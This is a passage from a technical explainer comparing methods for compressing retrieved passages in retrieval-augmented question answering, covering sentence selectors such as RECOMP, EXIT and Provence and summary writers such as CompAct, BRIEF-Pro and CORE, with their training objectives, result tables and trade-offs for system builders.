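| "The harbour board automated the lamp in 1978." | 1978 | negative | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Before training, the positive's share is e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^2.5 + e^1.0) = 7.4 / 22.3 = 0.33, and the loss is −log 0.33, or about 1.10. The sentence about 1870 has a share of 0.55, and the one about 1978 has 0.12. Each training step lowers a negative's score in proportion to its share, so the model learns mostly from the sentences it is most likely to confuse with the right one. After training, the positive's share is 0.90 and the loss is 0.11.

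For each new question, the compressor scores the sentences and passes along the best one for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, or the best two for HotpotQA. Xu and colleagues trained a separate compressor for each dataset.

### What one or two sentences preserved

With Flan-UL2 as the reader, the exact match scores were:

| Evidence | Natural Questions: tokens | EM | TriviaQA: tokens | EM | HotpotQA: tokens | EM |
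|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21.99 | 0 | 49.33 | 0 | 17.80 |
| Random sentences | 32 | 23.27 | 31 | 50.18 | 61 | 21.00 |
| Retriever's best sentences | 36 | 30.06 | 40 | 53.67 | 78 | 28.60 |
| RECOMP's sentences | 37 | 36.57 | 38 | 58.99 | 75 | 30.40 |
| Top passage in full | 132 | 33.07 | 136 | 57.84 | 138 | 28.80 |
| Top 5 passages in full | 660 | 39.39 | 677 | 62.37 | 684 | 32.80 |
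| Oracle sentences | 34 | 60.22 | 32 | 79.29 | 70 | 41.80 |

With the sentences RECOMP selected, the language model scored 2.4 to 3.4 points lower than with the five full passages, at a compression ratio of about 18 on Natural Questions and TriviaQA and 9 on HotpotQA. The selected sentences kept 84% of the improvement from retrieval on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and 74% on TriviaQA. On all three datasets, the model also scored higher with these sentences than with the full top passage, using fewer tokens.

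Training helped least on HotpotQA, where it improved on the retriever's own choice of sentences by only 1.8 points. Testing sentences one at a time misses pairs that are useful only together.

The learned preferences are also partly specific to Flan-UL2. When Xu and colleagues gave the same sentences to LLaMA-13B, the retriever's selections produced slightly better results than RECOMP's on TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

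### Why the oracle sentence looks so good

The oracle in the last row tries the sentences in the five passages and keeps one that leads the reader to the correct answer. On Natural Questions it scored 60.22, more than 20 points above the score with the full passages. That gap may overstate how much a better selector could gain, because the accepted answer appears in only 34% of the sentences the oracle keeps. It appears in only 57% of the sets of five full passages.

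Flan-UL2 therefore answered at least 26% of the questions correctly when the sentence did not contain the answer string. Its own knowledge explains many of these answers, since it answered 22% of the questions correctly with no evidence. Some others may be false misses.

The rest come from choosing sentences with the answer already known. Five passages contain about twenty sentences, so the oracle gives the reader about twenty attempts and keeps a successful one. If an irrelevant sentence had a 2% chance of leading the reader to the right answer, and the attempts were independent, at least one of twenty would succeed 33% of the time. Real attempts are far from independent, so the effect is smaller but in the same direction. A compressor can't reproduce it because it can't identify which attempt succeeded.

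Good evidence should help any reader model, but oracle sentences chosen for Flan-UL2 helped LLaMA-13B only about 40% as much as sentences chosen for LLaMA-13B itself. On Natural Questions, LLaMA-13B scored 30.89 with no evidence, 40.89 with Flan-UL2's sentences and 56.62 with its own. Luck isn't the whole explanation. When Flan-UL2 can answer a question without evidence, every sentence passes the test, so the oracle may pick one that is useless to a reader that can't.

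A builder who wants a more realistic upper bound could choose the sentences with one reader and score them with another, or accept only sentences that an entailment model classifies as supporting the answer. The same luck affects RECOMP's training data, because its positive examples come from the same kind of test. Most later methods get their labels in other ways.

### EXIT: judging a sentence within its document

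RECOMP encodes each sentence with only the page title for context, so the vector for "Edwin rebuilt it two years later" contains little information about a lantern room. RECOMP also passes on a fixed number of sentences, no matter how many are needed to answer the question. *EXIT* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems.

EXIT gives Gemma-2B, a small open language model, the question, a whole document and one sentence from it, and asks whether the sentence is relevant. The score uses the probabilities of the two possible replies:

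r = P(Yes) / ( P(Yes) + P(No) )

The system keeps every sentence that scores above 0.5 and joins them in their original order. The training labels come from HotpotQA, whose human annotators marked the sentences that support each answer. The negatives are other sentences from the same documents and sentences from unrelated documents. In a test on HotpotQA, the system kept 195 tokens when trained with both kinds of negatives, 287 without the unrelated sentences and 405 without those from the same documents. It was also less accurate when either kind was left out.

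With five passages and an 8-billion-parameter Llama reader, EXIT averaged 37.9 exact match (EM) over four question sets, compared with 34.4 for the full text and 31.4 for RECOMP's sentences. EXIT took 0.8 seconds per question, including compression, while the full text took 1.0 and RECOMP took 0.5. With a 70-billion-parameter reader, EXIT reduced the time from 8.4 seconds for the full text to 3.5 and raised the average EM from 38.8 to 42.5.

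EXIT's compression ratio was only 3.2, compared with 12.5 for RECOMP, so part of EXIT's advantage may come from keeping more text. Removing the document from the model's input lowered EM on HotpotQA from 31.6 to 30.4, but the output also shrank from 195 to 157 tokens. Including the document probably helps, though by less than the overall comparison suggests.

EXIT also needs a lot of computation, because it processes the document again for every sentence. Compression and reading together took 38 trillion operations per question, compared with 13 trillion for reading the full text with the 8-billion-parameter model. EXIT was still faster because a GPU can process many sentences in parallel, but it might lose that advantage on a server with no spare capacity.

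### Provence: pruning during reranking

Many retrieval systems already run a reranker, a model that reads the question and each passage together and reorders the passages. *Provence* (Chirkova, Formal and colleagues, 2025) adds sentence selection to that step. Its model, based on the encoder DeBERTa, outputs a relevance score for the passage and, for each token, a probability that it is worth keeping. A sentence is kept whole if more than half of its tokens have probabilities above a threshold.

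Provence is trained on labels generated by a language model instead of by people. Chirkova and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer 370,000 questions from web search logs, using one retrieved passage at a time and citing its sentences by number. They labeled the cited sentences as the ones to keep, or kept none if the model replied "No answer". Asking for an answer with citations gave better labels than asking for a list of relevant sentences.

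For one passage, the training loss is

L = −Σₖ log P(yₖ) + 0.05 × (s − z)²

where yₖ is the correct label for token k, s is the original reranker's score for the passage and z is the new model's score. The second term keeps the ranking close to that of the original model. On Natural Questions, the share of questions with a relevant passage in the top five was 83.0% with the original reranker and 84.4% with Provence.

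With the same two thresholds on every question set, Provence removed 50–80% of the text, a compression ratio of 2 to 5. Answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model lost little or no quality on question sets ranging from biomedicine to course syllabuses. Run as a separate step, Provence took 25 seconds for 50 questions, compared with 12 for RECOMP's selector and 194 for the token pruner LongLLMLingua. It adds almost no time if the system needs a reranker anyway. Removing half the text made the reader twice as fast when it processed 256 questions together, but only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast when it processed them one at a time.

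When Chirkova and colleagues inserted an answer at random positions in unrelated passages, Provence usually kept it but missed it more often at the very beginning or end. They attribute this to a shortage of training examples with answers in those positions. *Zero-Cost Multilingual Context Pruning for Retrieval-augmented Generation* extends Provence to more than 100 languages.

### EnComp: scoring a sentence by its removal

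Provence gives every token in a useful sentence the same label, including words such as "the". *EnComp*, first posted as LooComp, instead scores whole sentences by how much worse the passage would be without them. An encoder with 395 million parameters estimates z(q, P), a score for how well passage P can answer question q. During training, it also processes the passage with one sentence removed. The target for sentence sᵢ is the difference:

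Δᵢ = z(q, P) − z(q, P without sᵢ)

If the lighthouse passage scores 2.0 and removing the sentence about 1871 lowers the score to −1.0, that sentence's target is the difference, 3.0. If removing the sentence about 1978 lowers the score to 1.9, that sentence's target is 0.1. The model learns to predict these differences from a single pass over the complete passage, so it doesn't have to rescore the passage without each sentence when it answers real questions.

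When two sentences contain the same answer, targets like these make both look dispensable, because removing either one changes little. A second part of the loss reduces this risk by using HotpotQA's human labels to penalise the model unless each supporting sentence scores at least 0.35 above every non-supporting sentence.

When a question arrives, EnComp first drops every passage with an estimated probability of containing evidence below about 0.12. From the remaining passages, it keeps sentences with a predicted difference above about 0.01, up to a limit. In *EnComp*'s own tests, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions from five sets, using 20 retrieved passages for each:

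| Compressor | Compression ratio | Average EM | Compression time (seconds) | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full text) | 1 | 37.3 | – | – |
| RECOMP's selector | 8.4 | 29.8 | 0.036 | 0.9 |
| EXIT | 2.8 | 34.1 | 1.451 | 11.5 |
| Provence | 6.5 | 34.7 | 0.194 | 2.0 |
| AttnComp | 10.8 | 37.2 | 0.125 | 6.8 |
| EnComp | 6.3 | 37.0 | 0.045 | 1.9 |

With either EnComp or AttnComp, the attention-based method that keeps or drops whole passages, the model answered questions nearly as well as it did with the full text. EnComp was nearly three times as fast as AttnComp and needed much less memory, but AttnComp kept less text. Removing passages first probably helps both methods, since most of the 20 passages contain nothing useful for the answer.

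EXIT did worse than the full text in this test, although it beat the full text in Hwang and colleagues' experiments. The results conflict even when both papers use five passages, the same retriever and the same 8-billion-parameter reader. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Hwang and colleagues report 16.1 EM for the full text and 24.2 for EXIT, while *EnComp* reports 23.5 and 20.7. Differences in the reader's prompt or the preparation of the passages may be responsible. Either way, a compressor's advantage over the full text can depend on details unrelated to compression, so a builder should measure both in the system that will use them.

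### ECoRAG: checking whether the evidence is enough

A threshold applies to each sentence separately, so it can't show whether the chosen sentences together answer the question. *ECoRAG* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds a second model that checks this.

Their training labels also correct a fault in RECOMP's labels, which can credit a sentence for an answer the reader could give without it. A sentence is strong evidence only if the reader fails without it and succeeds with it. Any other sentence is weak evidence if the reader still succeeds when it is added to strong evidence, and a distractor if the reader then fails. A dual encoder like RECOMP's then learns from two contrastive losses, one that ranks strong evidence above everything else and one that ranks weak evidence above distractors.

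On HotpotQA, this encoder's ranking agreed with the human labels better than the rankings of two encoders trained differently. It scored 75.5, where 100 is perfect agreement about the top result. An encoder trained to prefer text that contains the answer scored 67.8, and one trained on whether removing the text makes the reader fail scored 70.7.

ECoRAG determines how much to keep by adding sentences one at a time, starting with the top-ranked one. After each addition, a 770-million-parameter model outputs a single token indicating whether the evidence is sufficient. The process stops when the evidence is sufficient or reaches a length limit.

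Jeong and colleagues retrieved 100 passages per question and used GPT-4o-mini as the reader. WebQuestions is another set of short factual questions. The scores are EM:

| Evidence | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.88 | 64.78 | 24.51 |
| 100 full passages | 36.09 | 56.21 | 21.11 |
| RECOMP's selector | 32.85 | 51.66 | 19.54 |
| ECoRAG | 36.48 | 65.34 | 30.17 |

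The compression ratios for ECoRAG were 22, 32 and 25. On TriviaQA, ECoRAG scored nine points higher than the full passages but only about half a point higher than no passages, so nearly all the benefit came from removing text that had misled the reader. On Natural Questions, where the passages helped, ECoRAG and the full text scored almost the same.

The check for sufficiency added 0.8 points on Natural Questions and 1.8 on TriviaQA. ECoRAG still gave the answering model an average of 632 tokens for Natural Questions, or about 17 sentences of the length RECOMP selected. That is a lot for questions with one short answer, which suggests that the checking model often found the evidence insufficient until it reached the limit. It learned from single sentences labelled as strong evidence or not, so it may also misjudge evidence that takes two sentences to make sense.

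With Flan-UL2 as the reader, answering the Natural Questions test set took 12.3 hours with full passages and 5.0 hours with ECoRAG, including 0.7 hours for compression.

### EffComp: choosing sentences as a set

Retrieved passages often repeat one another, and a compressor that processes them separately will keep every copy of a useful fact. *EffComp* (Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2026) first uses a reranker to cut 30 passages to 10, then puts the sentences of all 10 into one encoder, which selects which to keep by processing them together.

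Training has two phases. In the first, the encoder learns to keep any sentence that contains the answer string. This misses sentences that only connect the facts, such as the one that names a film's director when the question asks where the director was born. In the second phase, the encoder tries several selections for each question, and a reader answers from each. If τ is the share of the text that remains, the reward is

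α + (1 − α)(1 − τ) for a right answer, and −(1 − α)(1 − τ) for a wrong one

With α at 0.8, the reward for a right answer is 0.99 if the encoder keeps 5% of the text and 0.96 if it keeps 20%. For a wrong answer, the rewards are −0.19 and −0.16, respectively. The encoder therefore learns to keep less when the reader succeeds and more when it fails. After each round, it also trains directly on the best selection found so far for each question.

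Tungsununtham and colleagues left out questions that the reader could answer without any text, because these would teach the encoder to delete everything, and questions that it couldn't answer even with all the text, because these would teach the encoder to delete nothing. The second phase raised the share of supporting sentences kept in HotpotQA from 75.8% to 91.1%.

The reader was Gemma-2-9B, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 34.6% with all 30 passages to 36.3% at a compression ratio of 40. On TriviaQA, it rose from 77.4% to 79.5% at a ratio of 50. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it fell from 29.1% to 25.0%, but the drop came from the reranker rather than the sentence selector. Accuracy was only 23.8% with the reranker's ten passages in full, and 28.9% with EffComp without the reranker at a ratio of 12. When a system filters passages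 and then sentences, an evaluation should measure the survival rate for each step separately.

### Choices for a builder

Sentences seem the best default unit of selection. In Tungsununtham and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, a method that deletes single tokens scored 25.0% at a compression ratio of 5, well below sentence selection at much higher ratios. Keeping whole passages preserves context but limits the ratio, unless most passages are useless and the system can drop them. The main drawback of selecting sentences is that a long one may include a lot of irrelevant text along with the one useful clause.

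**Fixed number or threshold.** A system can select a fixed number of sentences or every sentence that scores above a threshold, which lets the number vary by question. On HotpotQA, EXIT scored 31.6 with its threshold and 30.2 with a fixed four sentences, although the threshold also kept about 30 more tokens. A threshold requires scores that are comparable across questions. When Chirkova and colleagues applied one to RECOMP's scores, the results were often worse than with a fixed number, because the range of inner products varies between questions. Thresholds work better with models trained to output a probability.

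Xu and colleagues add the page title to every sentence, and Chirkova and colleagues always keep it as the first sentence of the passage. The title helps identify the subject, as it does with ALCE's snippets. If several sentences come from one passage, placing the title once above the group saves tokens.

Sentences from the same passage should stay in their original order, which worked best in Hwang and colleagues' tests. For example, "A storm destroyed the lantern room in 1902" has to come before "Thorne's son Edwin rebuilt it two years later", or the year of the rebuilding is unclear. The order of the passages is less settled. Tungsununtham and colleagues put the most relevant passage first because they expect the reader to give it more attention there, whereas Xu and colleagues put the most relevant full passage last, next to the question. Both orders are easy to test with the reader that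 the system will use.

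## Training a model to write the summary

A sentence selector can't join facts from two passages or cut a long sentence down to its useful clause. A model that writes its own text can do both, but its training requires examples of good summaries, which question-answering datasets don't include. RECOMP trains its second compressor on summaries generated by a much larger model. Later methods also use a small model to write the summary, but change what it learns from.

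### How RECOMP learns from a larger model

Xu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 each training question with its top five passages. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, they asked for a two-sentence summary that could be used to answer the question. Flan-UL2, the reader, then answered once with the summary and once with no evidence. The two results decided what the small model should learn to write:

| Answer with the summary | Answer with no evidence | Training target |
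|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | the summary |
| wrong | right | an empty string |
| right | right | the summary (probably) |
| wrong | wrong | none, question dropped (probably) |

The last two rows are an inference, because the paper's text and pseudocode differ. In the text, Xu and colleagues drop every question that the summary doesn't improve, but in the pseudocode they keep questions where it makes no difference. On Natural Questions, they dropped 50% of the questions and gave 12.5% an empty target. The other 37.5% is very close to the share that Flan-UL2 answers correctly with GPT-3.5's summaries, so they probably dropped only the questions it got wrong both with and without the summary.

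A T5 model with 775 million parameters, already trained on summarisation, then learns to produce the target from the question and the five passages. It has about 4% as many parameters as Flan-UL2. Xu and colleagues trained a separate model for each question set.

### What the empty output is for

In RECOMP, an empty target marks a question that the reader model, Flan-UL2, answers correctly without the summary but incorrectly with it. ALCE's "irrelevant" label describes the passage, whereas RECOMP's empty string records the summary's effect on one particular reader. The small model that writes the summaries has no access to Flan-UL2's knowledge, so it has to predict from the question and the passages when an empty summary is safer.

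The guess seems to work fairly well. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5's summaries contained the accepted answer 45% of the time and the small model's 34%, yet the reader scored almost the same with both. When GPT-3.5's summary lacked the answer, Flan-UL2 copied a wrong one from it 85% of the time. With the small model's summaries, it did so 39% of the time, probably in part because some of them were empty and gave it nothing to copy.

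### Summaries beside selected sentences

These are the EM scores with Flan-UL2, with the number of tokens it received in brackets:

| Evidence | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECOMP's summaries | 37.04 (36) | 58.68 (32) | 28.20 (64) |
| RECOMP's sentences | 36.57 (37) | 58.99 (38) | 30.40 (75) |
| GPT-3.5's summaries | 37.12 (56) | 62.03 (41) | 31.60 (107) |
| Untrained T5's summaries | 25.90 (10) | 55.18 (7) | 23.20 (7) |
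| Top 5 passages in full | 39.39 (660) | 62.37 (677) | 32.80 (684) |

On Natural Questions, the small model matched its teacher with two thirds of the tokens and did slightly better than sentence selection. On TriviaQA, the two compressors performed about equally, with selection ahead by 0.3 points of EM and the summaries ahead by 1.1 points of F1. On HotpotQA, selection led by 2.2 points of EM.

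Xu and colleagues tested HotpotQA on only 500 questions, so a gap of 2.2 points is 11 questions. The order was the same when LLaMA-13B read the evidence, but that test used the same 500 questions. Cui, Weng and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *CORE*. They retrained both compressors from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and used a different reader. Summaries led by 0.3 points on Natural Questions and selection led by 1.0 on HotpotQA, so the reversal is probably real but small.

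GPT-3.5's summaries beat the selected sentences on HotpotQA, so writing as such isn't the cause. The small model failed to learn what its teacher could do, for several likely reasons. Combining facts from two articles is harder than restating one. Xu and colleagues also changed the prompt, asking GPT-3.5 for "a reasoning chain to answer the question". A small model that imitates such chains can get one step wrong and confidently lead the reader to a false answer, while a selector that misses a sentence only leaves out information.

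The training data may have added to the problem. To save money, Xu and colleagues wrote HotpotQA summaries only for the 56% of questions whose answer appeared in the retrieved passages. Only 4% of these summaries were empty, compared with 25% on Natural Questions. The small model was therefore trained on few examples of passages that couldn't answer the question, although the test included many.

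### CompAct: a running summary

RECOMP's writer reads five passages in one go. Yoon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *COMPACT*, handle thirty by reading them in segments of five. Their compressor, CompAct, is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. At step t, it receives the question q, the new segment Sₜ and the previous summary Cₜ₋₁, and it produces a new summary and an evaluation:

Cₜ, Eₜ = π(q, Sₜ, Cₜ₋₁)

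The evaluation gives a reason and a verdict of complete or incomplete. If the verdict is incomplete, the model moves to the next segment, and its prompt includes the last evaluation to indicate what to look for. If the verdict is complete, or after the sixth segment, the reader receives the latest summary without the evaluation. Yoon and colleagues found that adding the evaluation to the reader's input lowered scores in most tests.

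GPT-4o wrote the training examples from HotpotQA questions. For each one, it picked out useful sentences, summarised them in under 200 words without pronouns, and judged whether the summary was sufficient. Yoon and colleagues instructed it not to answer the question, because a summariser that goes straight to an answer tends to leave out the facts behind it. They balanced the 28,800 examples so that half the summaries were judged sufficient and half insufficient.

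One of CompAct's test questions asks for the eldest brother of the Mexican drug trafficker born on 12 March 1952. In the first segment, the third-ranked passage gives that birth date for Benjamín Arellano Félix and mentions six brothers. CompAct puts this in its summary, with a note that the eldest brother's name is missing. In the second segment, the seventh-ranked passage describes Francisco Rafael Arellano Félix as the oldest of seven brothers, one of them Benjamín. CompAct adds him to the summary and stops. The seventh-ranked passage doesn't give Benjamín's birth date, so without the summary from the first segment, nothing would connect it to the question.

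### When the second passage explains the first

That question works because the passages arrive in a helpful order. *BRIEF-PRO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the passages in the opposite order: "Roger Stuart Woolhouse is a biographer of a philosopher commonly known as what?" An early passage describes John Locke, "commonly known as the 'father of liberalism'". Only a later passage, which says that Woolhouse wrote a biography of Locke, shows that the earlier one contains the answer.

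Suppose CompAct met these passages in separate segments. The steps would probably go like this:

1. **First segment.** The question doesn't mention Locke, and the retriever has returned passages about other philosophers and biographers too. The summary has no reason to keep Locke's nickname and drops it.
2. **Second segment.** The summary now records that Woolhouse wrote about Locke. The evaluation says that Locke's nickname is missing.
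3. **Later segments.** CompAct looks for the nickname in new passages. It can't return to the first segment, so it succeeds only if another passage repeats the fact.

If the final verdict is still incomplete, a builder could add a second pass over the early segments, guided by the last evaluation. In this example, the second pass would look for what people call Locke, which is an easy search. Questions that CompAct completes the first time would need no extra computation.

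Reading everything at once removes the problem of order, but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Gu and colleagues' compressor received both passages in an 11,179-word input. It returned 140 words about Woolhouse and none of the passage about Locke, and the reader answered "John Locke".

### What CompAct gains and costs

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama reader and thirty passages, Yoon and colleagues report these EM scores:

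| Question set | Full text | RECOMP's selector, 4 sentences | CompAct | CompAct's compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 29.4 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 47.6 |
| MuSiQue | 6.5 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 37.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 25.4 | 29.9 | 31.0 | 51.2 |
| Natural Questions | 39.0 | 34.6 | 38.4 | 48.5 |
| TriviaQA | 68.9 | 67.6 | 65.4 | 49.4 |

CompAct did best on all three sets of multi-step questions. Its lead was largest on HotpotQA, the only set it was trained on, so part of that lead may not carry over to other data. It did worse than both alternatives on TriviaQA.

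CompAct is slow because it writes many tokens, one after another. For an average HotpotQA question it writes 649, while the reader writes 5. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that it takes longer than other compressors. The number of operations depends on how soon CompAct can stop. On Natural Questions, the whole system needed 19% fewer operations than reading the full text, but on MuSiQue, where the evidence is often incomplete, it needed 47% more.

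The benefit also varied with the model that read the summaries. On 500 HotpotQA questions, CompAct's summaries raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 from 36.0 to 42.2, left GPT-4o's almost unchanged and lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 52.0 to 44.8.

### ACoRN: labels from the passages that contain the answer

RECOMP's teacher summarises all five passages, so a misleading passage can spoil the training target. *ACoRN* (Kim, Jung and Lee, 2025) gives the teacher, again GPT-3.5, only the passages that contain the accepted answer. The small model still receives all five and has to learn to ignore those without the answer.

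Kim and colleagues also plant errors in the training passages. If N passages contain the answer and N is at least two, they may replace the answer in one of them with a wrong name or date. Each of these passages has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being altered, and the chance that they alter none is the same. For example, if three passages give 1871 as the year keepers first lit the lamp at Skerrin Point, they might change the date to 1878 in one passage but keep 1871 in the target summary.

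With three passages, the model can at least follow the majority. With two, if one gives the year as 1871 and the other as 1878, logic alone doesn't show which is right. The model can only rely on what it learned earlier or on odd wording in the altered sentence. It also learns to leave the disagreement out of the summary, so the reader never finds out that the sources conflicted.

With a T5 model of the same size as RECOMP's and an 8-billion-parameter Llama reader, the EM scores were:

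| Evidence | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 passages in full | 31.83 | 57.90 | 41.46 |
| RECOMP's summaries | 32.58 | 58.64 | – |
| ACoRN without planted errors | 35.15 | 58.57 | 44.10 |
| ACoRN | 34.97 | 58.20 | 45.60 |

ACoRN's compression ratios were about 16, 20 and 17. Its gain over RECOMP on Natural Questions evidently comes from the cleaner labels, because the version trained without planted errors did just as well. Training with planted errors helped only on PopQA. It made almost no difference on the other two sets, even when Kim and colleagues also planted errors in the test passages.

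Kim and colleagues also measured how often the answer string survived compression in that altered test. The rate on Natural Questions was 50% for RECOMP and 64% for ACoRN. On TriviaQA, it was 63% for RECOMP and 64% for ACoRN. Even ACoRN thus lost about a third of the answers that the retriever had found.

The labelling rule doesn't suit multi-step questions, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. In the Woolhouse example, the passage about Woolhouse doesn't contain "father of liberalism", so ACoRN would treat it as noise and teach the model to leave out the fact that connects him to Locke.

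### BRIEF-Pro: long inputs and copied targets

Gu and colleagues trained BRIEF-Pro, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, to compress inputs of 10,000 words or more in one pass. Few question sets have inputs that long, so they made their own. They took questions, mostly from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose supporting passages people had already marked, and surrounded each supporting passage and each distractor with more text from its Wikipedia page. The resulting inputs averaged 6,000 words.

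The targets come from the marked passages. A program removes the first sentence of a passage if that makes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model more likely to produce the right answer. It repeats this until it reaches a sentence that helps, then does the same from the end. The target is what remains of the passages, joined together. BRIEF-Pro generates its output word by word, as a summariser does, but it learns to produce mostly copied text. Keeping the middle of each passage intact also preserves the sentences that show what words such as "it" and "he" refer to.

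A user can ask for a number of sentences. Requests for 5, 10 and 20 produced averages of 6.2, 10.4 and 18.0. Without a request, the model chooses the length itself, and with that setting Gu and colleagues report these averages of EM and F1 over four sets of multi-step questions:

| Evidence | Compression ratio | Llama 8B as reader | Llama 70B as reader | GPT-4.1-nano as reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
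| Full text | 1 | 32.1 | 45.0 | 33.5 |
| RECOMP's selector | 33 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 29.2 |
| EXIT | 26 | 26.1 | 36.2 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted to summarise | 110 | 36.9 | 39.3 | 39.0 |
| BRIEF-Pro | 32 | 38.8 | 45.6 | 40.8 |

BRIEF-Pro helped the two weaker readers by about seven points and the 70-billion-parameter reader by less than one. Each set has only 200 to 254 questions, so that last gain is too small to distinguish from chance. The stronger reader could evidently find most of the evidence by itself, but with BRIEF-Pro its system took 14% as long as with the full text.

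The row for GPT-4.1-nano is a useful check on the value of training. Without being trained to compress, the model answered better from its own summaries than from the full text, and those summaries had less than a third of the tokens that BRIEF-Pro kept. But its summaries lowered the 70-billion-parameter reader's score by almost six points, so a compression ratio of 110 was too high for a reader that could use more of the text.

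BRIEF-Pro's results were worse on text from outside Wikipedia. On NarrativeQA, whose questions are about books and films, F1 with the 70-billion-parameter reader fell from 35.2 to 22.8. Questions about a plot often depend on details spread over many pages, but BRIEF-Pro was trained on questions that a few marked passages could answer.

### CORE: a reward for the reader's answer

All of these methods need a standard for a good summary, set by a person or a model. Cui and colleagues instead judge summaries by the reader model's answers. Their compressor, CORE, is a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the reader. It is a different system from the search harness of the same name.

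Training starts much as it does in RECOMP. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, writes summaries, and the small model learns from the ones that improved the reader's answers. Then comes reinforcement learning. For each question, the compressor writes five summaries, and the reader answers from each. A summary's reward depends only on the answer:

r = EM + α × F1

EM is 1 or 0, and F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Cui and colleagues chose α from 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 for each question set. The training method, GRPO, compares each reward with the other four:

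Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the five rewards) / (standard deviation of the five rewards)

The compressor becomes more likely to write summaries with a positive A and less likely to write those with a negative one. Suppose the question is when keepers first lit the lamp at Skerrin Point, the accepted answer is "3 March 1871", and α is 0.5:

| Reader's answer | EM | F1 | Reward | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 1871 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 1.92 |
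| March 1871 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| 1871 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.32 |
| 1870 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 1978 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.77 |

The partial credit distinguishes a vague answer from a wrong one. If all five answers earned the same reward, every A would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. RECOMP's selector similarly learns nothing when every sentence scores the same.

The EM scores with five passages were:

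| Evidence | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 38.03 | 64.10 | 32.99 | 29.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3's summaries | 37.73 | 64.13 | 33.59 | 27.99 |
| CORE before reinforcement learning | 34.18 | 60.31 | 28.96 | 30.25 |
| CORE | 41.02 | 65.63 | 33.67 | 36.72 |

CORE's compression ratios ranged from 15 to 22. Its summaries beat the full text on all four datasets. The advantage came from reinforcement learning, since the compressor trailed the full text on three of the datasets before that training.

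Some of the gain probably comes from phrasing. On Natural Questions, CORE scored 3.3 points higher in EM than DeepSeek-V3's summaries, but their F1 scores were nearly identical (50.40 and 50.39). On TriviaQA, CORE led in EM and trailed in F1. The most likely explanation is that CORE learned to match the wording of each question set's reference answers, which a model that wasn't trained on the scores couldn't do. On 2WikiMultihopQA, both scores were about seven points higher than with the full text, so CORE must have improved more than the wording there.

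The reward also doesn't depend on whether the rest of the summary is true. One test question asks for the paternal grandfather of Charles Bretagne Marie de La Trémoille, a French nobleman. CORE's summary names the right man, but it calls him the seventh duke of Thouars, who was his son according to the passages, and it refers to the nobleman as "her". The reader copied the name, so this summary would earn the full reward under the training rule. A wrong detail doesn't lower the reward if the reader doesn't use it, and neither does a correct answer that the compressor supplied from memory.

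### Is CORE's compression lossless?

Cui and colleagues first published CORE as "lossless compression". A later version, *Less Is More*, drops "lossless" from the title but keeps it in the text. They use the word to mean that the reader scores at least as well with the summary as with the full passages. The compression is lossy by the usual definition, since nobody could restore 712 tokens of Wikipedia from a 46-token summary.

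One of CORE's own examples asks when the US stopped drafting for the Vietnam War. The summary gives 1973 and mentions the defence secretary's announcement. It omits that the last conscripts reported for duty in June 1973 and that the draft law had been due to expire in June 1971, both of which are in the passages. The summary therefore couldn't answer a user's follow-up question about either point.

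Equal or higher accuracy doesn't even prove that the answers to the original questions survived. Here is an invented breakdown of 1,000 questions that would give almost exactly CORE's totals on Natural Questions:

| | Right with summary | Wrong with summary |
|---|---|---|
| Right with full text | 320 | 60 |
| Wrong with full text | 90 | 530 |

In this table, accuracy rises from 38% to 41%, but compression makes the reader miss 60 questions it used to get right. Cui and colleagues report only totals, so the real number could be higher or lower. A builder who stores the answers with and without compression for every question can fill in the table and read the ones that were lost. CORE can fairly be described as causing "no loss of accuracy on these four question sets". That's a good result, but it doesn't cover list questions, explanations, follow-up questions or citations, which the four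 sets don't test.

### Writing or selecting

For questions with one short answer in one passage, a selector is the better first choice. RECOMP's two compressors differed by less than half a point of EM on both question sets of this kind, and the selector is faster and can't invent anything. CORE does better than either, but training it requires questions in the style of the real ones and running the reader on every trial summary.

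The evidence for written summaries is strongest on multi-step questions. On these, CompAct and CORE beat RECOMP's selector by 1 to 6 points of EM, and BRIEF-Pro beat it by 12 to 14 points in the averages of EM and F1. However, RECOMP's selector is old and judges each sentence alone. EffComp, which chooses sentences as a set, also beat the full text on HotpotQA. None of these papers compares its summaries with EffComp's selections, so both are worth trying. There is no direct evidence here on list questions, but a summary writer trained to produce one short answer seems poorly suited to them.

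If the wording matters, as it does for contracts, dosages or anything the system will quote, the compressor should select text from the source rather than write its own. BRIEF-Pro is a compromise, because a program can search the source for each sentence of its output and reject those that don't match. The same check would reject nearly everything in RECOMP's or CORE's summaries.

Selectors have an inherent speed advantage because they don't write anything. A writer can still save time overall if the reader is much larger and the input is long, as with BRIEF-Pro and the 70-billion-parameter reader. With a small reader and five short passages, there is little time to save.

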